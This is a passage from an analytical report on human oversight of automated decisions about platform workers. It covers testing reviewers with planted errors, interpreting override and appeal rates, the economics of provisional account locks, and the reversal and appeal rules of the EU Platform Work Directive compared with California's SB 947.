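| Hard | 10% | 11% | 90% |

If the employer plants errors in cases chosen at random, the reviewer misses 18 percent. But more than half of the software's real errors occur in hard cases, so she misses 54 percent of those. Ghanem, following earlier work on software reliability, gives the general formula:

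share of actions that are wrong and missed = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when the two fail on the same cases. Here the product of the averages is 2% × 18% = 0.36%, and the covariance adds 0.72%, so three times as many errors escape as we would expect from the averages alone. The employer should therefore plant errors in the kinds of case where the software has gone wrong before. Carelessly assembled tests can be very misleading. Ghanem cites a model for finding flaws in code, which scored 68% on a popular test but only about 3% after researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled examples.

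Planted errors also help an employer interpret the override rate, the share of cases in which a reviewer changes the software's decision. With the symbols used earlier for the cost of waiting,

override rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *q*

where *c* is the share of errors she catches and *q* the share of correct decisions she wrongly changes. Suppose she overrides 3 percent of decisions. That could mean that the software is wrong 1 percent of the time, and that she catches every error but also changes 2 percent of correct decisions. It could equally mean that the software is wrong 4 percent of the time and she catches only half of the errors. The override rate alone can't distinguish a good system from one that is four times worse.

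If tests with planted errors and known correct cases show that *c* is 50 percent and *q* is 1 percent, the employer can solve for the error rate:

*p* = (3% − 1%) / (50% − 1%) ≈ 4%

A falling override rate is a good sign only if the reviewer still catches planted errors as often as before. Otherwise, she may have stopped checking, as Anthropic's testers seemed to do after 50 requests.

### What an operator can put right

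Some actions are reversible, some only compensable, and some neither.

| | Example | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | An agent deletes a file that has a backup | Restore the file | A short delay |
| Compensable | Software wrongly blocks a driver for six days | Pay the $900 she would have earned | The worry, and perhaps a late rent payment |
| Neither | A car injures a pedestrian, or an agent sends medical records to a stranger | Money, which does not undo the harm | The injury, or the stranger's knowledge |

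An action can move down this table as time passes, so it helps to find and reverse mistakes quickly. A bank can often recall a misdirected payment within minutes, but once the recipient has spent the money, the company may have to bear the loss.

Whether an action counts as reversible also depends on whose position one considers. A company may regard suspending a driver's account as fully reversible because restoring it takes one click, but the driver cannot recover the trips she missed. An operator that sorts actions by reversibility should ask whether reversal would put the affected person back where she started.

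### Acting first and confirming soon

If software takes a provisional step that a person must later confirm or cancel, whether the step is justified can depend on how long the wait is.

Suppose an unusual login suggests that a thief has taken over a driver's account and could withdraw $600 immediately. Locking the account prevents that, but if the login was the driver's own, she loses $15 for every working hour that the lock lasts. Locking is worthwhile if

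*q* × 600 > (1 − *q*) × 15 × *t*

where *q* is now the probability of theft and *t* is the number of working hours until somebody reviews the case. With a review within an hour, the company should lock the account if the probability is above about 2.4 percent. With a review after 50 working hours, it needs to be above 56 percent. A company that wants to act on weak evidence therefore has to review quickly.

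This argument works best when blocking a driver prevents a single large loss. If a dishonest driver steals a little every hour, a longer wait for review increases both the theft that a block prevents and the harm it does to an innocent driver. Faster review then reduces the harm to an innocent driver, but it does not strengthen the case for blocking her on a doubtful suspicion.

The calculation also counts every lost hour equally, although a lost hour does more harm to people with little money. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 food delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. That is at most about €250 a week. Workers who lose two weeks of that income may miss the rent, and back pay in the third week won't reverse an eviction notice. Lost shelter is even harder to make up for afterwards.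 If a booking site provisionally refuses a family on Friday evening and an employee approves them on Monday, the approval comes too late to give them somewhere to stay that weekend.

Provisional steps can also become permanent through neglect. Because the block is already in place, an overworked employee loses nothing by leaving the file for tomorrow, and when she does read it, automation bias may lead her to accept the software's decision. To counter this, a company can make the block expire after a few hours unless somebody confirms it, and pay the driver in the meantime. Paying $15 an hour during slow reviews would give the company a reason to hire enough reviewers. Automatic expiry is risky when the driver is suspected of violence, so the company needs someone on duty to review those cases.

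### Articles 10 and 11 of the Platform Work Directive

The directive deals with checking, reversing and appealing decisions. It covers both software that makes decisions about platform workers and software that supports those decisions, so calling a system advisory does not exempt it.

Article 10 mostly deals with faults in the system. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how individual automated decisions affect workers, and it must involve the workers' representatives. It must have enough staff for this, with the competence, training and authority to override decisions, and it may not punish them for using that authority. If the staff find a high risk of discrimination at work, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, the platform must take the steps needed to prevent a repetition, which may include changing the software or switching it off.

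Two years is a long interval for software that changes daily. In some countries it is also unclear who would represent the workers. According to Mondaq, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in January 2026 that a delivery area run purely through an app is not an "establishment" that can have its own works council, the usual body for such consultations.

Under the last paragraph of Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that is equally detrimental to the worker.

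Under Article 11, a worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that software took or supported, and discuss it with a contact person who has the authority that role requires. For a suspension, a refusal to pay or a similarly serious decision, the platform must give her written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. She or her representative can request a review, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks of receiving the request. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it or, if that is impossible, offer adequate compensation.

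The two deadlines run from different dates. If a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and she requests a review on 10 March, it must answer by 24 March. But if the suspension infringed her rights, the platform had to correct it by 15 March. A platform can be sure of meeting both deadlines only if it checks its suspensions without waiting for complaints.

The duty to correct also applies only to decisions that infringe a worker's rights. The recitals mention labour rights, non-discrimination and data protection. A suspension based on false location data would probably qualify, since data protection law requires accurate data, but a harsh decision based on accurate data might not.

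Article 11 does not apply to self-employed workers who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms, though Article 10 still does. The directive also excludes services whose main purpose is sharing assets, so it probably does not cover Airbnb hosts. Since it protects people who work, it does not help a rejected tenant or a Hertz customer.

### Whether an instant fraud suspension can be lawful

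Read literally, Article 10 forbids software to suspend a driver by itself, even for an hour, because it contains no exception for fraud or temporary measures. The recitals define restricting an account as any limit on a person's ability to work through it, including limits on access to assignments. A platform therefore could not avoid the rule by leaving a suspected driver's account open but sending the driver no rides.

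The wording gives a platform only a weak argument that people took the decision when they wrote the rule that triggers the block. The recitals state that a human being should "always" take these decisions, and they contrast the directive with Article 22 of the GDPR, which in some cases allows an automated decision if a person can intervene afterwards. If writing the rule were enough, nearly every automated suspension would comply and the paragraph would change almost nothing.

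Stolen accounts are a harder case, because a driver whose password has been stolen would want the software to lock out the thief immediately. The platform could argue that the lock stops an intruder and does not restrict the driver, but that argument fails whenever the login was really hers. It would be safer to ask for a second proof of identity that she can supply in a minute, or to delay only the withdrawal of money. Even a delayed payment might count as an equivalent detriment if it lasted long enough, and courts will have to decide how long that is.

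A fast suspension can still be lawful if a person makes the decision. If software flagged 288 drivers in a month, the number in the earlier fraud example, reviewing each case for 15 minutes would take about two and a half hours a day. A small team could do this, though someone would have to be available at night. The reviewer would need to read the evidence and be free to refuse. The Amsterdam court objected to Uber's "symbolic" reviews, so judges might also object if an employee only presses the button.

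### The missed deadline

Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, and most missed the deadline. By late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had acted, according to Human Rights Watch, and eight states, including Germany, had not even published a draft. A month earlier, The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) reported that no country had fully transposed it. Germany's labour ministry confirmed the delay and said that talks within the government were continuing, according to HeadTopics' *Deutschland verpasst Frist* (2026).

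On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to transpose the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", The Brussels Times reported. The Commission can also send a state a formal letter and eventually take it to the EU's highest court, which can impose fines. It recently sent such letters over 15 other directives, giving governments two months to reply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU crackdown intensifies as member states face legal action over missed law*. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in transposing rules on whistle-blowers.

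Until a state writes the directive into national law, a courier there generally cannot enforce it against a private company, because a directive does not by itself create duties for private parties. She still has her rights under the GDPR. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the directive, which employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite.

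### California's law on dismissal by software

California's governor signed a narrower law, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. The table compares it with the directive, using the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

| | EU directive | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Platform workers, including the self-employed for most of these rules | Employees in any industry |
| Human role | Takes every decision to restrict, suspend or terminate | Corroborates a disciplinary or termination decision that relies primarily on software |
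| Notice | Written reasons by the day the decision takes effect | Written notice, when the employer announces the decision, that it relied primarily on software |
| Right to a review | Yes, with an answer within two weeks | No |
| Maximum penalty | Fines up to the GDPR's limit | Civil penalty of $500 per violation, besides other remedies |
| Start | When each state transposes it | 1 July 2027 |

In California, the person who corroborates the decision may use the same data as the software. If faulty location data suggest that a delivery employee skipped his route, a manager can look at the same data and agree. The law lets her consult other evidence, such as witnesses or his personnel file, but doesn't require it. She has to check the result before the dismissal, because the employer may not use a result that she could not corroborate or found misleading.

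Employers also have a strong reason to keep records. Once someone shows that software played a part in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. Although a $500 penalty is trivial for a large company, the Labor Commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstatement, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

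California's SB 947 probably doesn't cover the drivers who have featured in most of the European cases. In June 2026 the bill still applied to "deactivation", according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators later replaced "worker" with "employee" and took "deactivation" out of the main rules. They also removed a worker's right to sue for damages, and replaced the right to a copy of 12 months of her data with a right to a description of it. "Deactivation" remains in the clause on the burden of proof, apparently by oversight, and a lawyer may be able to base an argument on it. The governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that covered independent contractors, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

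### Who appeals, and how often they win

Neither law requires companies to publish how many people appeal or how often appeals succeed. Under the directive, platforms must report how many workers they have and the workers' average hours and income, but not appeals. Workers' representatives will receive the evaluations under Article 10, which might cover appeals.

The court cases described earlier are too few to give a success rate, and people who go to court are likely to have strong cases. They may also have more support than most. The Uber drivers had the backing of a union or a human rights organisation, and Mary Louis was part of a class action. A worker with no organisation, lawyer or public attention may never get to court.

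Some of the directive's less noticed rules could help. A representative can request a review on a worker's behalf, and platforms may not punish anyone for complaining. Platforms must also let workers contact one another privately, so drivers the software blocked for the same false reason could find each other.

Even good statistics would need careful reading, because the success rate of appeals can fall when the appeals system improves. Suppose a platform suspends 1,000 drivers, 300 of them wrongly. Of those 300, 60 appeal, along with 20 rightly suspended drivers, and the reviewers reinstate 45, all of them wrongly suspended. The success rate is 56 percent, but only 15 percent of the wrongly suspended drivers got their accounts back. If the platform then makes appeals easier, 240 wrongly suspended and 260 rightly suspended drivers might appeal. Equally good reviewers would reinstate 180 of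 the wrongly suspended drivers, or 60 percent of the original 300, but the success rate would fall to 36 percent.

The platform can measure what appeals miss by reviewing a random sample of the suspensions that nobody contested. In the first version of the example, there are 920 of these, and about 26 in every 100 would be wrong.
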